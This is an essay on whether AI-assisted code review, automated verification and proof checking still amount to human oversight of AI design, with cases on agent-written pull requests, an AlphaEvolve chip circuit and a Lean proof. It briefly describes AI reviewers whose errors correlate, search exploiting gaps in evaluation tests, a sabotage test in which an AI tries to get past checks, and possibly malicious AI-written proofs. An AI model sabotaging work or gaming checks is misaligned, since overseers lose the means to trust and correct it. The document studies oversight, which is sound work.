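# Whether AI-assisted review still counts as human oversight of AI design

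## What it means for people to oversee changes to AI systems

Human oversight of AI design is the control people keep over how AI systems are built, which covers the code that trains a model, the training process and the chips that run it. For most of the field's history, people wrote the changes to these and other people checked them. AI systems now write many of the changes and do much of the checking. A person often still gives the final approval, but it is an open question how much that approval is worth when an AI helped the person reach it.

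In an ordinary case, an AI agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs) proposes a change to the code that prepares a company's training data, so that it removes duplicate documents faster. A second AI model reviews the edits and reports no faults, and the automatic tests pass. An engineer reads a one-paragraph summary, scrolls through some of the several hundred edited lines, and approves the change. The company now has a record that a human approved it, but much weaker evidence that the engineer would have noticed if the new code also removed documents that were not duplicates.

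### Who proposes, reviews and merges a change

A design change is a proposed alteration to an AI system's code, training process or hardware. Someone judges it before it takes effect. In software, the author usually submits it as a pull request, which is a set of edits with a description. Reviewers read it, comment, and approve it or ask for more work. Someone with the right permission then merges it into the main copy of the code. Many projects require one or two approvals before anyone can merge a change.

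In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe code review as both a quality gate and the way a project spreads knowledge and settles who is responsible for what. They surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about changes written by AI. Most did not object to AI authorship itself, but they wanted a stated reason for the change, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and own the code after the merge. The paper also distinguishes correctness from "reviewability", because a correct change can still be very hard to review if nobody explains why it exists. The respondents were stating preferences, and they may settle for less under a deadline.

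When an agent writes a change, a person has normally asked for it, and that person does not fit neatly as either author or reviewer. GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, treats the person more like an author. Someone who asks its Copilot agent for a pull request may approve the result, but that approval does not count toward any the project requires, so somebody else must supply one. Copilot's own reviews used not to count either, because they were always comments and never approvals, according to GitHub's earlier instructions. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let the AI's approval count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new edit cancels the approval, as it would a human one. In a project that requires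 only one approval and has switched the option on, the rule no longer guarantees that a person reviewed the change.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, though people may have read some of these, since an engineer can read code and merge it without leaving a comment. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. In the projects where the researchers could compare agents' changes with people's, the agents' changes went unreviewed slightly less often (29% against 35%). Among the changes that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 8% of those written by agents, against 25% of those written by people. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' changes were instructions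 to an AI, such as an order to fix a failing test.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' work receives independent review more or less often than human work therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The paper also cites other research in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. All of this evidence comes from public projects and is weak evidence about the training code inside AI companies, but it suggests that the number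 of approvals is a poor measure of human oversight.

### A verdict, a test result and a summary

The engineer in the example had three kinds of help, and they go wrong in different ways.

The second model supplied a verdict, which is its judgment, in ordinary language, of whether the change has faults. A verdict can be a miss, when it leaves out a real fault, or a false alarm, when it reports a fault that isn't real. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, describes the use of language models as judges throughout AI research, well beyond code review. Developers use them at very large scale to filter training data, grade solutions and help with safety training.

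The automatic tests are an automated verifier, a program that tests or proves whether a design meets a specification, which is an exact written statement of what is required. A proof can cover every input, while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, but neither checks anything the specification leaves out. If no test in the example counts how many documents remain, the tests will pass even if the new code deletes too many. With a verifier, much of the human work moves from reading the change to writing down what it must do.

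A summary determines what the engineer looks at, even though it seems the most harmless of the three because it need not contain any judgment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, makes the general point that a human check is only as strong as the layer the person can observe. Someone who reads only the summary can object to a bad plan, but if the plan is fine and the error is on line 212, they won't see it.

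### Two definitions of oversight

Approval by itself is plainly not enough for oversight, and two recent definitions help to say what else it takes.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Both understanding and control are necessary. Engineers do not oversee a change if they can see what is wrong with it but have no power to block it, or if they can block it but don't know what it does. Oversight is also a matter of degree, so a team can have more oversight of its data pipeline than of its chip designs.

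People can still oversee changes to AI systems when they have help from AI. Chan and colleagues compare this help to programming languages. Few programmers today read the machine instructions that their code turns into, yet they can build far more complicated software than their predecessors could and have it behave roughly as they intend.

From the definition they build a second idea, the oversight gap. It is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets:

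$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight demand} - \text{oversight achieved}.$$

They distinguish both terms from oversight capacity, which means the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools that make oversight possible. A company can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused to save money. Suppose a team carefully reviews fifty changes a week, and agents then raise the number of changes to five hundred. If the team still reviews fifty with the same care, its work is no worse than before, but the gap has grown.

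Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. It frees researchers from routine work, giving them time they could spend on review. Agents leave logs that human colleagues would never keep, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which people would not tolerate. Agents may also come to make fewer mistakes than people do. But they produce more work per hour for someone to review, their results may be harder to follow, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the close knowledge that lets them spot errors. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will be larger, and they propose ways to measure them. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected human oversight to decline as AI does more of the research, because researchers already find it hard to understand fully what today's systems produce and competition leaves little time to try.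 This was informed opinion from July 2025, and nobody at the workshop had measured the decline.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses on supervising AI systems in use, in settings such as hospitals. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. The activity "may be technologically supported", so this definition also allows AI help. Effective oversight results in fewer and less severe harms.

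The two definitions are more similar than their wording suggests. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the need and have enough control to act on it, which is close to Chan's pair. They add that oversight must be "deliberate", meaning that someone has to assign the role and train people for it, so an engineer who happens to glance at a change is not doing oversight. They also warn of an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

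The definitions differ in how they measure oversight. Harm is the right thing to care about, but a low rate of harm does not show how much the person contributed and how much the assistant did. If the second model in the example is very good, few bad changes will get through even if the engineer approves everything unread. For design changes, the definition from Chan and colleagues is therefore more useful, with the added requirement that the overseers are people. People oversee the design of AI when they understand the process well enough, and have enough informed control over it, to get the results they intend.

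### The argument that trust merely moves

Against the idea that AI-assisted review can meet this definition stands a short argument:

1. The person cannot judge the change unaided, and so relies on the assistant.
2. The person cannot judge the assistant's verdict unaided either.
3. So the decision rests on the assistant, and the person's approval only passes it on.

The opening premise is false for small changes, because a competent engineer can simply read them. It becomes true as changes get longer, more specialised or more numerous, which is when people most want help.

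The argument depends mainly on the claim about verdicts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains why having another AI check the assistant may not help. The paper models an evaluator by which pairs of cases it can tell apart. Certifying that one evaluator perceives enough requires a sharper evaluator, which is open to the same doubt. Every step in this chain uses an evaluator whose own adequacy nobody has certified, even if the chain eventually ends.

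*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that using very general AI systems to supervise other such systems moves the gap in certification without ever closing it. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. This proves less about the review of design changes than it may seem to, because a reviewer needs to assess only the change at hand, not every possible program, and can reject the change if nobody can assess it.

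*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a more practical worry. If the AI that checks the work has the same weaknesses as the AI that does it, their errors are correlated, meaning both fail on the same items more often than they would by chance. The amount of checking then appears to rise while the actual reliability of the work falls.

Some researchers would accept the conclusion, or even aim for it. Jan Leike leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he hopes for a model "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". Relying on such a model might turn out well. But a system can deserve trust without anyone overseeing it, and a company that relied on such a model would have replaced oversight with trust.

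### Dependence on experts and instruments

One reply is that people have always depended on things they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that a person can have good reason to believe a claim without holding any evidence for it, so long as they have good reason to think someone else does. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. None of them could have done the work alone. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder beliefs than someone who deferred. If relying on others ruled out understanding, nobody would understand much of modern physics, so the engineer who relies on the second model is not in an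 unusual position.

But Hardwig required that the chain of appeals to authority end with someone who possesses the evidence. It does in the physics collaboration, because somebody worked out each number. In the training data example, an agent wrote the code, a model reviewed it and an engineer read the summary. It is debatable whether a model possesses evidence in Hardwig's sense, but no person in that chain does. Asking more experts about the first one doesn't help, since on Hardwig's account that only extends and refines the reliance on experts.

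Hardwig shows that deferring can be rational, but rational deference does not by itself amount to oversight. For example, passengers rationally defer to a pilot without overseeing the flight.

### Tests on cases with known answers

A stronger reply disputes the premise that the person cannot judge the assistant. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig made laypeople's trust seem blinder than it has to be. For example, only an astronomer can tell today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who sees a series of such predictions come true has good reason to trust the forecaster, without learning any astronomy.

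Engineers can test an AI reviewer by planting known faults in a batch of changes and counting how many it misses. They can also include sound changes to count false alarms, and recheck its old verdicts when bugs appear later. These tests give them evidence about the reviewer that doesn't depend on its own reports. Chan and colleagues propose a test of this kind, in which an AI instructed to sabotage research tries to get past a company's checks.

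Such a score carries over only to cases that resemble the tested ones. Chan and colleagues concede that the test has to run in a closed-off environment, which makes it less realistic, and that a model told to misbehave may do so differently from one that misbehaves unprompted. The people who set the test can also plant only faults they know how to recognise. *What Lies Beyond Perception* states a formal version of this limit, in which a person cannot grade an assistant on telling apart two cases that look the same to that person. Track records also take time to build, because a flaw in training data may not show up in a model's behaviour for months, and nobody may ever trace it back.

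Two assistants are not automatically better than one, either. Write $H$ for "the change is sound", $X$ for the first model's approval and $Y$ for the second's. Goldman shows that the second approval adds evidence only if

$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H),$$

that is, only if the second model is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Say that, after the first approval, the odds that the change is sound are 9 to 1. If the second model agrees 90% of the time in either case, its approval leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If it agrees with 90% of correct approvals but only 30% of mistaken ones, they rise to 27 to 1. So a company that adds a second reviewer needs to know how often the two fail together, and the separate error rates will not tell it that.

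### Evidence that is easier to check than the change

The remaining reply seems the best of the three where it applies. Some verdicts come with evidence that a person can check faster, and with less skill, than the change itself. Suppose the reviewing model reports that the new code deletes one of two different documents whenever they share a title, and supplies such a pair. The engineer runs the code on the pair and sees one document disappear. The engineer could not have found the fault in a reasonable time, but can now confirm it without relying on the model, so the argument that trust merely moves to the model does not apply.

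Easy checks exist only for some errors. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, observes that overseeing a machine's work takes little competence where such a check exists, but a great deal where the machine's errors are hardest to see. It adds that people judge their own understanding poorly, and the least competent judge it worst, so someone may not notice when a check is needed. The paper is about students, and professional engineers may do better.

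The bigger limit is that a reviewer can demonstrate a fault but usually can't demonstrate that a design has none. The engineer in the example approved the change based on a report of no faults. The exception is a formal proof that a design meets its specification, which a separate program can check.

So the argument holds only for reviews where the person has no relevant record of the assistant's mistakes and no evidence apart from its verdict.

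### Four questions to put to a case

Human oversight depends partly on whether a person decided what counts as a good change. If the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, and nobody read them, a pass shows only that the agent's work is consistent with itself. An engineer who wrote the specification, or who read and understood it, may rely on a machine for every later step and still have real control.

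Planted faults, a failing input that anyone can run, and an independently built tool can each let a person discover that the assistant was wrong without taking its word for it, whereas asking the same model whether it is sure still relies on its word.

One question is whether the person's judgment ever changes the outcome. Over a whole year, an engineer might approve exactly what the assistant approves. A careful engineer with an excellent assistant could produce the same record as a careless one, so agreement alone doesn't show whether the engineer was careful. It would help to examine the disagreements: whether there were any, who prevailed, and who turned out to be right.

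*Can the person stop the change and answer for it?* In an experiment from a different field, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or only one of them available. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while there was no significant difference between those with two, four and six options. Only the single-option group made more accurate decisions, because the AI kept a correct action available in every emergency except the last, where any action led to a crash. The participants came from an online panel and had nothing at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Even so, Faas and colleagues' warning about pseudo-choices, options that appear on the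 screen but could not change anything, applies to software too. A reject button is a pseudo-choice if the engineer has four minutes per change and no authority to hold up the release.

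## A chip circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve and checked by verification tools

Chip engineers relied on automated verifiers long before language models could write code, and these tools can prove properties of a circuit that nobody could establish by reading it. This makes chip design a favourable case for AI-assisted review. In 2025 Google reported that an AI system, AlphaEvolve, had rewritten part of one of Google's AI chips and that the rewrite had passed the company's checks.

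### What Google reported

The chips are Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, which Google designs for training and running AI models. Much of their work is multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Engineers describe the circuits in Verilog, a language that looks like program code but specifies hardware. Software called synthesis tools then turns the Verilog into a design made of logic gates, small components that each compute a simple operation such as "and" or "or".

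AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, proposed a change to the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The change removed unnecessary bits, and Google included it in a TPU then in development. An earlier AI system, described in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, arranged blocks of circuitry on the surface of these chips. AlphaEvolve instead edited the logic inside a block, where a mistake could make the chip compute wrong answers.

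Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the checks in the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*. They write that the aim was to reduce the area and power of an already highly optimised circuit while keeping its function. The final proposal had to pass "robust verification methods", and TPU designers validated the change as correct. They call the change "a simple code rewrite" and add that synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently found the same improvement.

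So the finished chip might have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. But the overlap is also evidence that the rewrite was sound, because a synthesis tool applies logical rules and is unlikely to make the same mistake as a language model.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of Google's next-generation TPUs. By then AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in TPU design. The announcement does not identify the circuit, which may be the one from 2025. A short edit can be hard to think of, so "simple" and "counterintuitive" could both describe the same change. Still, the checks reported in 2025 may not cover the circuit Dean described.

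Google has not published most of what an outsider would need to judge the oversight. It has not released the Verilog, said how much area and power the change saved, named the verification methods, or explained what the designers did to validate the change. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the architecture of two new TPUs in detail but does not mention AlphaEvolve. Outsiders would find it especially useful to know how many of AlphaEvolve's proposals the designers rejected, and why, because one approved change reveals little about whether the designers' judgment affected the outcome.

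### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve needs a starting program that already works. The user marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function, a program that takes a candidate and returns one or more scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares what follows to natural selection. The system repeats these steps:

1. It picks an earlier candidate from a database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
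2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model responds with edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the result.
5. It stores the new candidate with its scores, so that later rounds can build on it.

The database keeps a variety of candidates as well as the best scorers, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on one idea. In the 2025 version, a fast Gemini model supplied most of the candidates and a stronger one occasionally supplied better ideas. Users can order tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak candidates fail early and use little computing time. This leaves room for longer tests on the rest, and Novikov and colleagues put the practical limit at around 100 hours of computing for a single candidate.

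Nobody has to look at the candidates during the search. The user controls it mostly through the evaluation function, and this kind of search is good at finding gaps in that function's tests. Suppose the function gives smaller circuits higher scores but tests them only on small numbers. A circuit that gives wrong answers for large numbers can then outscore a correct one, because it can leave out the parts that large numbers need. An engineer might leave the same gap in the tests for a colleague's work, but the colleague would not try thousands of variations and keep the highest-scoring ones.

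The white paper does not describe the evaluation function for the TPU circuit, but it does describe quite different safeguards for some of AlphaEvolve's other work. When the system edited low-level code for running language models, automatic tests compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. When it wrote a formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, the formula could only rank machines that existing software had already found able to run the job. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

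Writing down what counts as a good result can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions. In effect, they learned what they wanted by seeing what the system did with their earlier attempts to state it. This work is a substantial form of human control, although it doesn't involve approving a finished change.

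### How equivalence checking works

Google has not said which methods it used. Equivalence checking, a standard way to check a rewritten circuit in the chip industry, aims to prove that the old and new versions behave identically. The old version serves as the specification.

Engineers can compare the two circuits by simulating both on the same inputs and checking whether the outputs match. They can try every input for a small circuit, but a circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible pairs of inputs, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. Testing a random sample catches faults that affect many inputs, but if the circuits differ on only one pair, a billion random tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it.

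A solver can cover all the inputs without trying them one at a time. The checking tool first joins the two circuits into a larger one, known as a miter:

1. Both circuits receive the same input.
2. Each pair of matching outputs goes into an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.
3. The tool combines these results into one signal, which is 1 if any pair of outputs differs.
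4. The solver searches for an input that makes the signal 1.

If $f_i(x)$ and $g_i(x)$ are the $i$-th output bits of the old and new circuits for input $x$, the signal is

$$D(x) = \bigvee_i \big(f_i(x) \oplus g_i(x)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR and $\bigvee$ means "at least one of these is 1". The circuits are equivalent if no $x$ gives $D(x)=1$.

The solver is often a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. As *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) explains, a solution is an input on which the circuits differ, and if the solver proves that no solution exists, the circuits are equivalent. The solver saves time by reasoning about many inputs together. For example, if it can show that setting a certain signal to 1 leads to a contradiction, it can rule out every input that would set that signal to 1.

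When a solver reports that two circuits differ, an engineer can confirm it by running both on the input that the solver found, but there is no such quick test when it reports that they are equivalent. Some solvers therefore record their reasoning steps so that a separate program can check them. The solvers described in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* return "unknown" when a problem exceeds their limits, and an engineer should not treat that answer as a pass.

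In the worst case, the time that known methods need to check whether two circuits are equivalent grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But *Equivalence Checking using Cryptol* points out that the check is easy when the circuits have a similar structure. Checking tools use this similarity in a technique called sweeping, which *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes as the most common method. The tool simulates the circuits on some inputs and notes which internal signals seem to match. A solver then tests each apparent match, working from the inputs toward the outputs, and the tool merges the signals that the solver proves equal. *SMT-Sweep* (2025) explains that when two signals turn out to differ, the tool adds the input that separated them to its later simulations, which exposes other false matches.

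Removing a few bits leaves most of a circuit unchanged, so the TPU rewrite was probably easy to check this way. A radically new arrangement of gates would have fewer internal matches with the original, so some circuits that look strange to engineers may also be harder for the tools to check.

### A three-bit adder

A small adder shows what such a proof depends on. It adds two 3-bit numbers, each between 0 and 7. The largest sum is 14, which is 1110 in binary, so the adder needs four output bits. An AI system proposes removing the leftmost output bit to save area and power.

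Suppose the rest of the chip never sends this adder a number above 3. The largest sum is then 6, or 110 in binary, and the fourth bit is always 0. Each input has four permitted values, which makes 16 pairs, and the two versions produce the same sum for every pair.

| Inputs | Original adder | Adder without the fourth bit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 0110 (6) | 110 (6) |
| 1 + 7 | 1000 (8) | 000 (0) |
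| 7 + 7 | 1110 (14) | 110 (6) |

A solver can show that the fourth output bit is never 1 without trying the 16 pairs. That bit is the carry from the third column of the sum. The column adds the third digit of each number and any carry from the second column, and it produces a carry only if at least two of these three are 1. Numbers up to 3 have 0 as their third digit, so at most one of the three can be 1. For an adder of 64-bit numbers whose leading digits are always 0, the same reasoning covers $2^{126}$ pairs of inputs in a few lines.

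If numbers up to 7 can occur, the smaller adder is wrong for 28 of the 64 possible pairs. For example, it gives 6 as the sum of 7 and 7. A checking tool with no limit on the inputs will find one of these pairs and report that the circuits differ, but with the limit in place it will report that they are equivalent. Both results are correct because the engineer has specified a different range of inputs for each check.

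The tool cannot determine from the adder alone whether it will ever receive a 7 as input. That depends on the circuits that feed the adder and, eventually, on what people use the chip for. Somebody has to know where the limit of 3 comes from and take responsibility for it.

### Responsibility for the input assumptions

Engineers often have good reasons to restrict the inputs that an equivalence check covers. CIRCT, an open-source project that builds tools for circuit design, includes an equivalence checker. In an example from CIRCT's *Logical Equivalence Checking*, the tool confirms that a circuit that multiplies by two matches one that uses addition. Some of the project's own conversions pass the check only when the inputs are restricted. A note in the project's code (CIRCT, 2024) describes this problem for an operation that shifts the digits of a number to the left. If the shift is out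 of bounds, the result is undefined, and the conversion to simpler gates picks an arbitrary value. The two versions can then disagree on inputs that nobody should use, so the check cannot succeed until the engineer states which inputs are allowed.

Testing tools have a similar feature. XLS, a hardware design toolkit from Google, lets users supply a function that discards invalid inputs before a test. Without such filters, engineers would waste time on failures that could never occur. But a filter can hide a real fault. If an engineer tells the tool that the adder will never receive a 7, the counterexample disappears, even if that is false.

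Google has published a case in which an AlphaEvolve optimisation depended on the range of the inputs, although it changed software for TPUs and not the chips. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the system to speed up programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The largest single improvement came from deleting a step that converted numbers to an 8-bit format, which cut the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. An earlier stage of the program guarantees that these numbers lie between 0 and 255, a range that their original format could represent.

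The original format, bf16, represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but it cannot represent 257. The deletion is therefore safe only because of the earlier stage. If an engineer later changed that stage to produce larger numbers, the faster code could start giving wrong results even though nobody had edited it.

Gorantala and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's candidates for correctness on sets of inputs, many of them random, and separately checked that the encryption settings were still secure. A programmer then reviewed the best program and merged it. The researchers write that an automatic equivalence check could in principle reduce the need for human review, but that checking their programs this way is an unsolved research problem. So only the programmer's review could check correctness beyond the chosen inputs, and it was also where someone was most likely to notice the dependence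 on the 0 to 255 range.

People can take responsibility for an assumption with more or less care. For the adder, an engineer might ask a colleague whether the inputs ever exceed 3 and type the answer into the tool. It would be better to prove that the circuit feeding the adder never produces a larger number. The engineer could also add a monitor that reports any larger number during simulation. These measures replace an assumption about the adder with one about an earlier circuit. Traced back far enough, the signals come from outside the chip, and people have to decide which inputs it should handle.

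It isn't public whether the TPU rewrite relied on an assumption of this sort. Synthesis tools normally remove logic only if they can show that it has no effect, given the design and any constraints the engineers supply. Since these tools found the same improvement, the bits were probably unnecessary given the rest of the Verilog, and the designers may not have had to assume anything else.

### Faults that an equivalence check cannot find

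An equivalence check assumes the old circuit is correct. If the original adder gave the wrong answer for 2 + 2, a new version with the same error would pass. Engineers look for such errors in other ways, such as comparing the circuit with a separate description of what it should compute. That description may also be wrong or leave out a case nobody considered.

The basic form of the check also does not cover timing. Signals take time to pass through gates, and a chip reads the results at regular ticks of a clock. A circuit that produces the right sum just after the tick will pass on a wrong value. Engineers analyse timing, area and power with separate tools, and a design has to satisfy all of them before manufacture.

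Security also needs its own check, because two circuits can give identical outputs while drawing power in different patterns, and an attacker may be able to learn secret data from those patterns. Gorantala and colleagues raise a related concern about cryptographic software, where a language model's errors could allow this kind of attack.

The verifier may itself contain a bug. Recorded proofs reduce this risk, and aviation has formal rules about how much evidence a tool needs before it can replace a human check. But even with a perfect verifier, the equivalence check establishes only whether the new circuit computes what the old one did for the permitted inputs, not whether Google should build a faster AI chip.

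### Oversight of a circuit that seems counterintuitive

Dean's remark suggests the objection that oversight requires understanding, and that engineers who find a circuit counterintuitive seem to lack it. They may have approved the circuit only because it passed the verification tools' checks.

The chipmaker Nvidia is in the same position as Google. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports on a talk by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, about an AI system that designs arithmetic circuits by trial and error. Dally called its designs "bizarre" and said they were 20 to 30% better than human ones. One of its 64-bit adders takes up 25% less area than an equivalent from standard design tools. OpenAI's experience was different, at least at first. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the company's models had found ways to shrink parts of its own chip, and that its experts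 recognised them as ideas already on their lists, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans weeks*. The objection is much weaker against changes like those, because the experts already understood them.

AlphaEvolve writes its suggestions in Verilog, the language Google's engineers use every day. Novikov and colleagues argue that this fosters trust and makes adoption simpler. Their argument is good for a small rewrite, since a designer can read the altered lines and work out why the bits are unnecessary. AlphaEvolve's formula for assigning jobs in data centres fits in seven lines, and Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug it.

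A design written in a familiar language can still be hard to understand. An engineer can follow every line of an unusual adder and not see why it adds correctly. Trusting a design is also different from overseeing it, and tidy, familiar code may even encourage people to approve it faster. AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model score candidates for qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, so Google could ask for clear designs as well as readable code. The results would depend on how the model scores simplicity, but engineers could judge whether the designs were easier to follow.

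A stronger reply is that engineers can understand what a circuit does without understanding how its gates do it. They know what addition is, and an equivalence check can show that a strange adder gives the same answers as a familiar one. They already rely on synthesis tools to produce arrangements of gates that hardly anyone reads. If the strange adder passes the check and meets its timing and power limits, the engineers have good control over the result, even if none of them would have thought of the design.

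This reply works less well when someone reuses the circuit. Suppose the small adder goes into the next generation of the chip, where inputs can reach 7. An engineer who knows why the fourth bit was unnecessary will see the problem at once. One who knows only that the adder passed its check may not think to rerun the check with the new range. Engineers overseeing a counterintuitive circuit therefore need to know the conditions under which it is correct and record them where the next team will look, though they don't need to follow every gate.

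Chip designers are now starting to use AI in verification as well. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, verification is the longest stage of Nvidia's design process, and Dally's team is trying to shorten it with AI. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits of the company's first chip and sped up the cycle of design, measurement and verification. The team took nine months to get from an initial design to one ready for manufacture.

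Whether this weakens human oversight depends on which part of verification the AI takes over. If it helps find a proof and an independent program checks every step, engineers have as much reason to accept the result as before. If it also writes the specification or decides which inputs to exclude, and nobody reviews those choices, it could approve the three-bit adder by assuming that no input is ever 7. Neither company has explained publicly how it divides this work.

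## A computer-checked proof too long to read: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Mathematicians also use automated verifiers, and in November 2026 they relied on them to accept a proof that nobody had read in full. The proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude. He released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

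Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper because a full written version would have been unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He had set the direction of the work, but credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts. He warned that his own account of them, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", but said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

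### How a proof checker works

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean divides the work between two programs. A large one, the elaborator, expands what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into a proof in a minimal language. A small one, the kernel, then checks that proof step by step against fixed rules.

The kernel treats every proof as an object with a type, and the type is the statement that the object proves. Suppose $h$ is a proof of "if $A$ then $B$", and $a$ is a proof of $A$. One of the rules lets an author combine them:

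$$h : A \to B, \quad a : A \quad \Longrightarrow \quad h(a) : B.$$

The result, $h(a)$, is a proof of $B$. If the author puts a proof of another statement $C$ where $a$ should be, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step, regardless of how plausible $C$ is or who wrote the proof. A long proof contains a huge number of steps like this, so checking it takes more computing time but no more insight.

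The author's skill and honesty therefore don't matter to the result. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users in his slides that they don't need to trust him or his automation, only the small kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that this makes the system well suited to AI. A language model can make wild guesses while looking for a proof, because the kernel will reject those that fail.

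*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, addresses the worry that having one computer check another's work is circular. It replies that a program that follows logical rules literally has little in common with a language model. The same reply applies to the synthesis tools that independently found AlphaEvolve's improvement.

### The statement, the definitions, the axioms and the checker

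*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement people intended. The chapter also tells readers to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, allowing for code that tries to mislead them. People could skip the argument itself, but they still had several things to examine.

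They had to start with the statement. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for any complex number $s$ with a real part above 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to the other complex numbers (except 1) by a standard method. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

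A small error in the formal statement could have made the proof worthless. If the statement had covered only numbers with a real part above 1, it would have been true and easy to prove, because the function has no zeros there. The kernel would still have accepted the proof. But people other than Alpöge wrote the statement, and so decided what would count as success. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib over a year before the proof existed.

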